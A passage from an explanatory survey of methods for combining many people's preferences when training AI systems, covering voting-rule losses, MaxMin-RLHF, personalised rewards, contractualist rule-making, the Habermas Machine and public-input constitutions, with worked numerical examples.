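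These gains provide little evidence about how well the method combines different people's preferences. One annotator scored every answer, so there was no disagreement to resolve, and preferences based on a single score can't form a cycle. Leaving out the stronger model's answers lowered performance by 6 to 10 percentage points, as did each of two other changes, which suggests that part of the gain came from learning from that model. GPT-4o was also the annotator, the source of the added answers and the final judge, and AI judges tend to favour models trained on their own output. Tsai and colleagues acknowledge that the theoretical guarantees don't hold for the practical version.

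### The best guarantee, and near-duplicates

Nash learning also has a guarantee about total utility. Halpern and colleagues report that maximal lotteries achieve the lowest distortion any method can guarantee from one comparison per person. This distortion is about η/2 when η, the reliability of people's choices, is large. The guarantee still holds when training penalizes drift from the starting model, if we compare the trained policy with others that stay equally close to that model.

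Even the best possible guarantee can allow a large loss of utility. In the medical warning example, the shorter answer won 51% of the votes, so Nash learning would also drop the warning that ten people badly needed. The best achievable average utility is 4.4 times the average under Nash learning, which is within the limit of 5 for η = 10.

Exact copies of an answer don't affect a maximal lottery, but Halpern and colleagues note that near-copies can, however close they are. Suppose raters split 50–50 between an answer for the bypass and one against it, so a coin toss between them is a maximal lottery. If a developer adds a reworded version of the answer in favour, and one more rater prefers it to the answer against, the lottery always selects the reworded version. If the developer instead rewords the answer against and gains one rater that way, the lottery always selects that version.

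### Losses that follow majorities

An, Nakshbandi and Du (2026), in *Differential Voting*, keep a single score for each answer and change the loss. One rule they target is the *Kemeny rule*, which picks the ranking that contradicts the fewest of the raters' comparisons. In the 60/40 example, the 100 raters make three comparisons each. The ranking A, B, C contradicts 80 of these 300 comparisons, B, A, C contradicts 100, and B, C, A contradicts 120, so the rule ranks A first.

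Let d be the score of the answer a rater chose minus the score of the one they rejected. The *Soft Kemeny* loss for that comparison is

$$\sigma(-d/t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{d/t}}$$

This is close to 0 when the scores clearly agree with the rater and close to 1 when they clearly disagree. The constant t controls how sharply it changes between the two. The paper proves that as t shrinks towards zero, the best scores approach the Kemeny ranking, or the best ranking that the reward model can represent. The training procedure is otherwise the same as before, and it doesn't require knowing who made each comparison.

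This loss can also avoid the reversal that Hollender and Kraiczy found with a single rater, where a large gap in thoroughness outweighed a small one in politeness. When t is small enough, every wrongly ordered pair adds about the same amount to the loss, so the rater's own weights have the lowest loss because they order all three pairs correctly.

A second loss, *Soft Copeland*, is meant to rank answers by the number of head-to-head contests they win. It uses another S-shaped curve and adds a penalty on large gaps between scores. An and colleagues prove that it favours the majority's choice in a single pair, but this doesn't establish that the scores for a whole list follow the Copeland rule. Each comparison adds to the loss, so a large majority still affects the scores more than a narrow one. For the 23 raters, the Copeland rule gives a three-way tie, while this loss with a weak penalty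 ranks B first, as the Kemeny rule does. A strong penalty keeps the scores in the range where the curve is almost straight, so the ranking again follows the Borda count.

In simulations with five, seven or nine options, Soft Kemeny came much closer to the Kemeny ranking than ordinary training did, and Soft Copeland usually found the Copeland winner when there was a stable one. Each option had its own independently adjustable score, so the experiments didn't test a language model or a reward model that has to generalise. Training could also be harder at scale because the S-shaped curves are nearly flat at both ends, so a model that starts out strongly favouring the wrong option in a pair gets little correction.

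### The sign estimator

*The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025) uses the same loss for a different goal, which is to rank answers by their average utility. Its method looks for scores that agree with as many of the raters' choices as possible (the Kemeny objective) and smooths this objective with the same curve.

Their justification rests on the assumption that tastes are symmetric, so that deviations above and below the average are equally common and equally large. If two answers have the same average utility, individual differences cancel and the votes split evenly. Raising one answer's average moves votes towards it, so the majority always prefers the answer with the higher average utility, and a method that follows majorities ranks the answers correctly.

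Ordinary training can get this ranking wrong even when tastes are symmetric, because it gives less weight to people with firm preferences. Aouad and colleagues show that, when scores are linear and the differences between answers follow a normal distribution, each person's weight is proportional to the average variance of their choices. A choice someone makes 99% of the time has a variance of about 0.01, compared with 0.25 for a coin toss.

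The test of the estimator used 200 simulated people, each a language model prompted with a real person's survey answers, and 43,834 pairs of chatbot answers. With 200,000 comparisons, the angle between the estimated tastes and the true average fell from 63° under ordinary training to 41°. The share of pairs on which the estimate disagreed with the average fell from about 12% to 8%. The simulated tastes were not exactly symmetric, so the method tolerates some departure from symmetry. But the simulated people were fairly alike, differing by about 10 percentage points on average in their chance of choosing an answer. In theory, halving the error in the angle takes about eight times as many comparisons.

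The assumption fails when a minority cares much more than the majority, so the sign estimator would drop the medical warning too. In the 60/40 example, if first, second and third places are worth 1, 0.5 and 0, B's average utility is 0.7 and A's is 0.6, but the sign estimator ranks A first.

### Protecting the worst-off group

MaxMin-RLHF, which Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues proposed in 2024, trains a reward model r_g for each group of raters g. It then looks for the policy that maximises

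$$\min_g\; E_{y\sim\pi}\big[r_g(y)\big]$$

minus the usual penalty for drift. The developer doesn't have to know the groups in advance:

1. Choose a number of groups and start with a different reward model for each.
2. Assign each rater to the model that best predicts that rater's choices.
3. Retrain each model on the comparisons of the raters assigned to it, and repeat steps 2 and 3 until the groups settle.
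4. Train the policy to raise the expected reward of whichever group currently fares worst.

In the 60/40 example, suppose first, second and third places are again worth 1, 0.5 and 0. If the model gives A with probability p and B otherwise, the expected score is 0.5 + 0.5p for the sixty raters and 1 − p for the forty. These are equal when p is 1/3, so the model gives A a third of the time and B the rest, and each group's expected score is 2/3. The sixty would get only 0.5 if the model always gave B, and the forty would get 0 if it always gave A.

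The method ignores the size of each group. It would choose the same mixture if 99 raters wanted A and one wanted B, so a few raters with unusual tastes can have a large effect if the algorithm gives them their own group. The method also needs the groups' utilities to share a zero as well as a unit. Adding 1 to the forty raters' utilities wouldn't change any of their choices, but the sixty would then always have the lower utility, so the model would always give A. Bradley-Terry scores have an arbitrary zero, so the developer has to choose one, for example by giving a refusal a score of 0 in every group.

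The number of groups matters too. Aouad and colleagues tried the grouping steps on their simulated people to estimate average tastes. Using two groups worked better than ordinary training, but using three or five worked worse than using two, possibly because each reward model had less data. The sign estimator did better than all of them without using raters' identities. The experiment provides evidence about how hard it is to find the groups, but it didn't test whether the worst-off group gained.

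### From the sum to the minimum

A developer may want something between the average and the worst-off person. Park, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*, estimate a reward model for each rater and combine them with a family of rules based on six axioms from social choice theory. For n raters and a negative number α, the combined reward is

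$$R_\alpha(y) = \frac{1}{\alpha}\,\log\!\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_i e^{\alpha r_i(y)}\right)$$

As α approaches 0, the combined reward becomes the average of the raters' rewards, which ranks answers in the same order as the sum. As α becomes more negative, the combined reward approaches the lowest reward any rater gives the answer. The policy then maximises the combined reward in the usual way.

The winner can depend on α. The table gives the combined rewards in the 60/40 example when the sixty raters who rank B second value it at either 0.5 or 0.1.

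| α | A | B, if worth 0.5 to the sixty | B, if worth 0.1 to the sixty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close to 0 (average) | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.46 |
| −5 | 0.18 | 0.59 | 0.20 |
| Very negative (minimum) | 0 | 0.50 | 0.10 |

If B is worth 0.5 to the sixty, B wins in all three rows. If it is worth 0.1 to them, A wins on the average and B wins in the other two rows.

Even when set to the minimum, this rule differs from MaxMin-RLHF because it combines the rewards for each answer before training the policy. The trained policy always gives B, so the sixty have an expected reward of 0.5. MaxMin-RLHF compares each group's expected reward under the whole policy, so it can mix the answers and give everyone an expected reward of 2/3.

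Park and colleagues also let raters show how much they like each answer by giving it a probability. They prove that combining these probabilities can be equivalent to combining rewards under the Plackett-Luce model, which extends Bradley-Terry to longer lists by making the chance of choosing an answer proportional to e^r, where r is its reward. The developer raises each rater's probability for an answer to the power α, averages the results across raters, raises that average to the power 1/α, and rescales so that the probabilities sum to 1. If the sum of e^r over all answers is the same for every rater, this gives the same probabilities as first combining the rewards with R_α.

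As α approaches 0, the pooled probabilities become the geometric pool. In the 60/40 example, with B worth 0.5 to the sixty, that pool gives A 36%, B 40% and C 24%, the same choice probabilities that average rewards of 0.6, 0.7 and 0.2 produce. The linear pool (α = 1) favours an answer that some people love over one that everybody likes moderately. A developer who averages raters' stated probabilities therefore gives extra weight to the raters who like an answer most, which is the opposite of protecting the worst-off.

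These rules need either enough comparisons from each rater to fit a separate reward model or raters who can state meaningful probabilities. Their results also depend on the scale of the rewards. A Bradley-Terry model fitted to one person's choices sets that scale by how consistent the choices are, so a careful rater gets larger gaps between scores than a careless one with the same tastes. Raters may also misreport their preferences, and Park and colleagues design charges that make honest reporting each rater's best strategy.

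### Keeping several reward models

A developer can also keep the disagreement instead of reducing it to one compromise. A 2025 method by Halpern and colleagues fits a small set of weighted reward models so that, for each pair of answers, their combined votes match the share of raters who prefer one to the other. In the 60/40 example, two models are enough. One ranks the answers A, B, C with a weight of 0.6, and the other ranks them B, C, A with a weight of 0.4.

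The system can then show users both A and B, let each user choose a model, or pick a model at random for each request. Picking at random gives A 60% of the time and B 40%, so the minority gets its preferred answer in proportion to its size. If first, second and third choices are worth 1, 0.5 and 0, the majority averages 0.8 and the minority 0.4. The overall average is 0.64, which is less than the 0.7 that B alone would give. Random choice is most attractive for creative requests, where it also keeps the model from repeating a few high-scoring answers.

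The method doesn't require data on who made each comparison, but it can infer groups that don't exist, because pooled votes don't show which preferences occur together in the same person. For example, one of its models might favor long, technical answers even if the raters who like long answers prefer simple ones.

### Personalised rewards

Personalisation goes further and estimates a reward for each user. Few users supply enough comparisons to train a whole model, so Park and colleagues describe every answer by a short list of features ψ(y) that all users share, and give each user i a list of weights θᵢ:

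$$r_i(y) = \theta_i \cdot \psi(y)$$

The method learns the features from everyone's comparisons and each user's weights from that user's own comparisons. This works best if users' tastes are varied enough to cover every direction in the feature space. For users with very little data, the paper groups similar people and learns one set of weights for each group. Larger groups provide more data for learning the weights, but the weights then fit each member less closely.

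In the 60/40 example, a personalised system gives A to the sixty who prefer it and B to the other forty. Everyone gets their favourite, so average utility rises to 1, higher than any single answer can achieve. This is a strong reason to personalise tone, length and level of detail.

This reason is weaker when the answers concern a public question. A is an argument for the bypass, so the sixty would read only the case they already like. Halpern and colleagues warn that personalising can narrow what people read and reinforce their existing views, and they cite calls to limit personalisation. Personalising is also a problem for questions of fact. If Elif and Frank disagree about whether two medicines are safe together, giving each the answer they expect could lead one of them to take a dangerous combination.

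### Decisions that need one answer

Personalisation also can't settle a decision whose result everyone has to share. The town either builds the bypass or doesn't, whatever the chatbot tells each resident. Ana and Ben use the same platform, so a filter that removes posts from Ben's side affects both of them. An agent that spends a couple's joint savings can't fully follow both people's wishes when they conflict.

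Some requests affect people other than the user. Someone who asks for help writing a false accusation against a neighbour may be delighted with the result, and a reward model fitted to that user's preferences would score it highly. The comparisons used to train the model don't include the neighbour's preferences. A limit on such requests has to apply to every user, so somebody must decide how much the interests of people outside the conversation count.

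A system also needs a default for users it knows nothing about, and a rule for which features of an answer it may personalise. For example, a developer could let users choose the tone but keep one standard for medical facts and harm to others. People will disagree about this rule, and personalisation can't settle the disagreement because the rule determines what may be personalised.

### The methods compared

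The third-to-last column shows each method's choice in the 60/40 example, where first, second and third place are worth 1, 0.5 and 0 and there is no penalty for drift.

| Method | Rule it applies | Choice | Data it needs | Known failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash learning | Maximal lottery | A | Ordinary comparisons | Ignores how much people care, and near-duplicates can change the result |
| Soft Kemeny loss | Ranking that contradicts the fewest comparisons | A | Ordinary comparisons | Corrects confident mistakes slowly |
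| Soft Copeland loss | Close to Kemeny with a weak penalty on gaps, Borda with a strong one | A or B | Ordinary comparisons | May not follow the Copeland rule |
| Sign estimator | Average utility, if tastes are symmetric | A | Ordinary comparisons | Overrides a minority that cares much more |
| MaxMin-RLHF | Highest expected utility for the worst-off group | A 1/3, B 2/3 | Several comparisons per identified rater, and a common zero and unit | Ignores the size of groups |
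| Park and colleagues' family | Anything from the average to the minimum | B | A reward model or stated probabilities for each rater | Depends on α and on the unit of the rewards |
| Several reward models, picked at random | Each model's favourite, in proportion to its weight | A 60%, B 40% | Ordinary comparisons | May represent groups that don't exist |
| Personalised rewards | Each user's own preferences | A for the sixty, B for the forty | Several comparisons per user | Can't settle shared decisions |

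## Agreed rules and deliberation instead of summed preferences

Some rules, such as a ban on helping one person defraud another, have to apply to every user, however much a developer personalises a chatbot. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think the people affected should negotiate rules they can all accept, even if they never agree on what is valuable, rather than have a developer choose the rules by adding up people's preferences.

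### The case against adding up preferences

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also argue on practical grounds that people's answers may not measure what the developer cares about. Suppose a developer asks users whether they would enjoy a chatbot that writes copyrighted stories, and most say yes. The total may estimate their enjoyment well, but the developer never asked whether copying was fair to the writers. Averaging can also do harm when most raters overlook a demeaning stereotype that its targets would notice at once. The paper suggests that copyright holders might have a veto in the first case, and that developers might ask the people most affected in the second.

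They object on political grounds to one powerful AI system that maximises the combined preferences of humanity. Such a system would face the problems of a centrally planned economy, because it would have to infer billions of people's wishes and work out how to satisfy them together. Companies that answer to investors and governments have little incentive to build anything so impartial. If one of them tried, it might well impose its own values on everyone else.

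The most basic objection to summing preferences is that they may not be quantities that can be added. Someone choosing between two careers may think that neither is better but that they aren't equally good, in which case no utility function represents her preferences. Even if one did, comparing her gain with another person's loss would require a moral argument, which utility theory doesn't supply.

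Zhi-Xuan and colleagues therefore propose different rules for different kinds of system. A personal assistant should serve its user without harming other people, and a self-driving car should follow the rules of the road. They draw on *contractualism*, the view that a rule is fair if people can justify it to everyone affected on grounds nobody could reasonably reject.

They also consider what happens if people can't agree. Developers could follow the rules that people would agree to if they negotiated, which takes less effort than real negotiations. If a system hardly affects outsiders, each group can run its own. For dangerous systems, which seriously harm others, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues hope that people will at least agree on minimum safety standards. They argue that agreeing on such rules is easier than agreeing on how to rank every possible outcome.

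### The utilitarian reply

A utilitarian can answer that any procedure for settling conflicts trades some people's interests against others', even if it doesn't use numbers. A copyright veto puts one author's claim above the enjoyment of any number of readers. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues themselves would give one person's wish to avoid severe illness more weight than another's wish not to wear a mask.

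A procedure that avoids adding may also choose what everyone likes less. Suppose the owner of Ana and Ben's platform proposes two new rules.

| | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Label disputed claims | +5 | −1 |
| Let users appeal against removals | −1 | +5 |
| Adopt both rules | +4 | +4 |
| Adopt neither | 0 | 0 |

If each person can veto any rule that makes them worse off, neither rule passes, even though both people would prefer both rules to neither. Harsanyi's theorem supports a similar point about lotteries, but this example involves no risk, so doubts about expected utility theory are not a reason to dismiss it.

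Ana and Ben could solve the problem by negotiating over the two rules together. With thousands of people and dozens of rules, somebody will object to almost any package, and some will hold out for a better deal. Hypothetical agreements avoid holdouts, but someone has to predict what people would agree to. One standard prediction is the option with the highest Nash product, which is another formula for combining utilities.

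This reply is less effective against the practical and political objections. A utilitarian can accept that negotiated rules would produce better results than a system that tries to maximise total utility directly, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues acknowledge that one might defend such rules by their consequences.

### What discussion can change

When people disagree because some lack information, negotiation has an advantage over any formula. Suppose 60 of a town's 100 residents support the bypass, all because they expect it to cut traffic. Of the rest, 25 oppose it because they expect it to attract more cars, and 15 oppose it to protect the meadow. If a good study convinces everyone that the road would cut traffic, support rises to 85. If the study convinces them of the opposite, all 100 oppose the road. No formula applied to the original 60 to 40 vote could have produced either result.

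In the first case, the 15 who love the meadow still object, so the town needs a vote or some other rule to decide. New facts can also create disagreement, as the traffic study did between Carla and David. Discussion may also end Ana and Ben's spurious agreement about the filter, which would be an improvement.

### Group statements from the Habermas Machine

The best-tested system for AI-assisted deliberation is Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine. Its name comes from the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that rational people would reach agreement if they could deliberate under ideal conditions. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tested it with 5,734 people in the UK. A discussion has five steps:

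1. About five people each spend five minutes writing a private opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
2. A language model uses their opinions to write many possible group statements.
3. A second model predicts how each person would rank the statements, and a voting rule combines the predicted rankings to select the best ones.
4. The participants rank the selected statements themselves, and the same voting rule picks a winner.
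5. They write private criticisms of the winner, the system produces revised statements, and they vote again.

The system holds a simulated election before each real one. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, report that the simulated election contributed more than any other component to people's approval of the statements. An earlier version added up predicted approval or protected the least satisfied person, while the later version uses rankings, which avoid comparing the strength of different people's preferences and give participants less to gain by exaggerating.

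One suitable voting rule is the Schulze method, which compares chains of majority wins. A chain's strength is the number of votes for the winner in its narrowest win. Among the 23 raters in the first example, A beat B with 12 votes, B beat C with 13, and C beat A with 15. B's chain to A through C therefore has a strength of 13, which beats A's direct win of 12. B's chain to C is also stronger than C's chain to B, by 13 to 12, so B wins. Near-copies of a statement don't split the vote under this method, which matters when a language model writes the candidate statements.

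To compare the system with people, Tessler, Bakker and their co-authors recruited 75 groups of six and made one member of each group its mediator. These mediators had some training and could earn a bonus for writing popular statements. Participants preferred the AI's statement to the mediator's 56% of the time. The AI's statements were longer, at about 126 words to the mediators' 105, but participants still endorsed them more strongly after the researchers adjusted for length. The mediators weren't professionals, so the result doesn't show that the system beats a skilled human.

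### Convergence and the influence of minorities

In the main experiments, the gap between the shares of participants on each side of a question grew by about eight percentage points on average from before the discussions to after them. In a group of five, one person switching to the majority side widens the gap by 40 points, so the average effect is equivalent to about one such switch in every five discussions. In one set of experiments, the share of groups with everyone on the same side rose from 23% to 39%.

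When 372 participants in a separate experiment read and rated one another's opinions instead of group statements, the average gap didn't change. In the rounds that the human mediators won, their statements seemed to work about as well as the AI's, so the benefit may come from any mediator who looks for common ground.

The researchers also ran a virtual citizens' assembly with 200 people representative of the UK population, who discussed nine questions over three weekly sessions. Opinion shifted in a consistent direction on five of them. For example, support for reducing the number of people in prison rose from 60% to 75%, while views on Brexit didn't change. It is hard to tell why opinions shifted. The assembly had no expert testimony and the system doesn't check facts, so participants may have changed their beliefs, their values or only their willingness to go along with the group. A position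 on prisons combines beliefs about crime with values about punishment, and the study didn't measure these separately.

The evidence on minorities is mixed. The researchers used a language model to place each opinion and each group statement on a scale from "agree" to "disagree". People in the minority made up 29% of their groups on average, and the first statements gave their views a weight of 29%. The weight rose to 36% after the criticisms. But people's own positions moved towards the majority more often than towards the minority: the majority grew in 29–32% of the discussions that began with a disagreement, and the minority grew in 20–26%.

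Volpe (2025), as summarised in *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026), objects to optimising for consensus at all, because Habermas didn't think deliberation should steer people towards it. The Habermas Machine's developers reply that people may endorse a statement as a fair record of a disagreement. Discussion can also be useful when people's views don't converge. In *Leveraging AI for democratic discourse*, Argyle, Bail and colleagues (2023) gave one person in a divisive online conversation an AI assistant that suggested how to word messages. The other person reported a better conversation, and both became more willing to let their opponents express their views, but neither changed position on policy.

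In larger groups, a statement that 1,000 people can endorse may also be short and bland. The 2026 paper suggests dividing 1,000 residents into 100 tables of ten, finding common ground at each table, and then combining the tables' statements in two further rounds, first within ten clusters of tables and then across the clusters. If each round simply followed the majority, 216 of the 1,000 residents could decide the result, with six people at each of six tables in six of the clusters. Random seating makes this very unlikely, and the method is meant to find common ground rather than a bare majority, but nobody has yet shown that it works at this scale.

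### A constitution from public votes

Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Collective Constitutional AI*, asked the public to write principles for a chatbot. Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, recruited 1,002 US adults, representative by age, gender, income and region. They excluded people who were unfamiliar with generative AI, because pilot studies that included them had produced poor data. Participants used Polis, a website where people vote on one another's statements and add their own without discussing them. They submitted 1,127 statements, and the researchers removed duplicates and unsuitable ones, leaving 275.

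An algorithm then sorted the participants into two groups by how they had voted. Each statement's score was the share of the first group that agreed with it multiplied by the share of the second. This score, a Nash product of the groups' approval rates, favours statements that both groups like.

| | Larger group (two thirds) | Smaller group (one third) | Overall approval | Score with two groups | Score if the larger group splits in half |
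|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement 1 | 98% | 70% | 89% | 0.69 | 0.67 |
| Statement 2 | 86% | 86% | 86% | 0.74 | 0.64 |

In this invented example, statement 2 scores higher although fewer people approve of it. If the algorithm had divided the larger group into two halves with identical views, statement 1 would have scored higher. The smaller group's protection therefore depends on how many groups the algorithm finds.

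The researchers kept the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 separate ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's own constitution. The lowest qualifying score was 0.723, so statement 2 would have qualified and statement 1 would not. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that this process is still a kind of majority rule. The scoring protects a large group with shared views but gives no special protection to someone who disagrees with most of their own group.

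In Constitutional AI, a second combination happens during training, when a model compares pairs of responses according to the written principles. Its choices are then used to train the chatbot. The training process settled conflicts between principles because Huang and colleagues didn't ask the public how to resolve them. They did merge similar statements so that repetition wouldn't give popular ideas extra weight.

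They trained one model on the public's principles and another on Anthropic's, and kept everything else the same. Both models did about equally well on tests of language, mathematics and helpfulness. The public model showed less social bias in all nine categories tested. But its answers matched the opinions of every US political group less closely, by two to three percentage points, probably because it more often declined to give opinions. The researchers had no direct measure of how well either model followed its principles, so these results show that public input is practical but not that the model did what the public wanted.

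### OpenAI's surveys

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) started from the company's Model Spec, an existing set of rules for how its models should behave. About 1,000 people in 19 countries each ranked four possible responses to each of 5 to 20 prompts and explained their choices. A reasoning model ranked the same responses according to the Model Spec, and its rankings agreed with participants' about 80% of the time. The model had already been trained on human preference data, so some of that agreement may come from its training rather than from the rules.

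Researchers and AI models then looked for changes to the Model Spec that would bring it closer to participants' views. The automated version kept proposals that improved agreement with the rankings. This scoring combines everyone's judgements, but OpenAI's internal reviewers made the final decisions and rejected or postponed some proposals. The company concentrated on widely shared preferences, left disagreements between participants for later research, and didn't ask participants whether the final proposals matched what they meant.

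In 2023 OpenAI also paid ten teams to design ways for the public to take part in decisions about AI. Moats and Ganguly (2025), in *Bringing AI participation down to scale*, reviewed that programme and encouraged other forms of participation, perhaps from outside the technology industry. An outside body could at least choose its own questions, whereas OpenAI chose both the prompts in its survey and the changes it adopted.

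Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026), in *CoVal*, used data from the same OpenAI survey to study why people preferred one response to another. For each prompt, participants had rated six criteria for a good response from −10 to +10, and could add criteria of their own. If n people rated a criterion, its weight in the full scoring system is

$$\text{mean rating} \times n^{1/4}$$

A response's score is the sum of the weights of the criteria it meets, rescaled. If 16 people give a criterion an average rating of 4, its weight is 4 × 2 = 8, the same as a criterion that one person wrote and rated 8. In a plain sum of ratings, the 16-person criterion would count eight times as much. If eight people rate a criterion +10 and another eight rate it −10, its weight is zero, so the most divisive criterion has no more effect than one everyone is indifferent to.

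A shorter version keeps up to four highly rated criteria that don't conflict. Hitzig and colleagues acknowledge that it often reflects the dominant views among participants. In a follow-up with 982 people and 140 prompts, individuals preferred the higher-scoring response a little over 60% of the time. Averages are easier to predict than individual preferences, and the scores matched the crowd's average ranking for about 75% of pairs. The short version did as well as the full one.

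### AI representatives and recorded disagreement

Participants have limited time. *Habermolt* (2026) points out that systems like the Habermas Machine speed up the mediator's work but still require people to read, write and come back as the discussion develops. It proposes that AI representatives deliberate for them.

*Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (2026) tries a similar approach with 368 personas, profiles that stand in for members of the public. An AI agent interviews each persona, and the agents together draft three to ten rules for how groups of AI agents should behave. The personas then rate from 1 to 5 how well the draft represents their views, and check whether it includes the rule they most wanted. This check is a useful test of minority influence, because the average rating can be high even when the draft leaves out the rule some personas most wanted.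 Choosing between drafts by average rating would mean summing preferences again.

*Living constitutions* (2026) suggests marking each provision of an AI constitution as settled, contested or underdetermined, and revising the document over time. This keeps a record of the disagreements that Collective Constitutional AI filtered out. In a simulation, the process still worked when half the citizens acted in bad faith, as long as 75% of the deliberating body's members had good intentions. Marking a provision as contested doesn't determine how a model should answer questions about it, so somebody still has to choose a default, such as presenting both sides.

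### The communication cost of agreement

Reaching agreement can take far more communication than voting. Nayebi (2026), in *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, considers N participants, who may be people or AI systems, and M objectives, such as helpfulness and privacy. Each participant has their own beliefs about the state of the world and estimates how well each objective will be met. They exchange estimates and learn from one another until, with high probability, any two participants' estimates for each objective differ by at most ε. Nayebi proves that for some objectives and starting beliefs, every possible procedure needs at least on the order of

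$$M\,N^2\,\log(1/\varepsilon)$$

bits of communication. Doubling the number of objectives doubles this minimum, and doubling the number of participants quadruples it. The result holds even for perfectly rational participants with unlimited computing power.

Pooling requires less communication because people don't have to reach agreement. If each person reports one estimate per objective and the developer averages them, communication grows with the number of people, N, instead of N². For 1,000 people, that is roughly a thousandth as much.

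Nayebi also gives a procedure that always reaches agreement, even if participants start from different probabilities, as Critch thinks real people do. The number of messages it needs is at most on the order of

$$M N^2 D + \frac{M^3N^7}{\varepsilon^2\delta^2}$$

where D is the number of possible states of the world and δ is the allowed chance of failure. Doubling the number of participants multiplies the second term by 128. The gap between N² and N⁷ is so wide that the theorems give little idea of how long a real group would need. The lower bound also describes the hardest cases, and many groups will have easier ones.

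This kind of agreement concerns beliefs only, since everyone evaluates the same objectives, so the theorem leaves out the cost of negotiating over values.

Nayebi concludes that developers should seek agreement on a short list of objectives instead of trying to cover every human value. This supports Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' preference for a limited set of rules. He also recommends concentrating on the situations where safety matters most, because random examples seldom reveal rare dangers. If two participants' beliefs differ only about a one-in-a-million danger, a procedure that learns from random samples may need around a million samples to find the disagreement. Asking directly about that danger would be much quicker, provided someone has thought of it.
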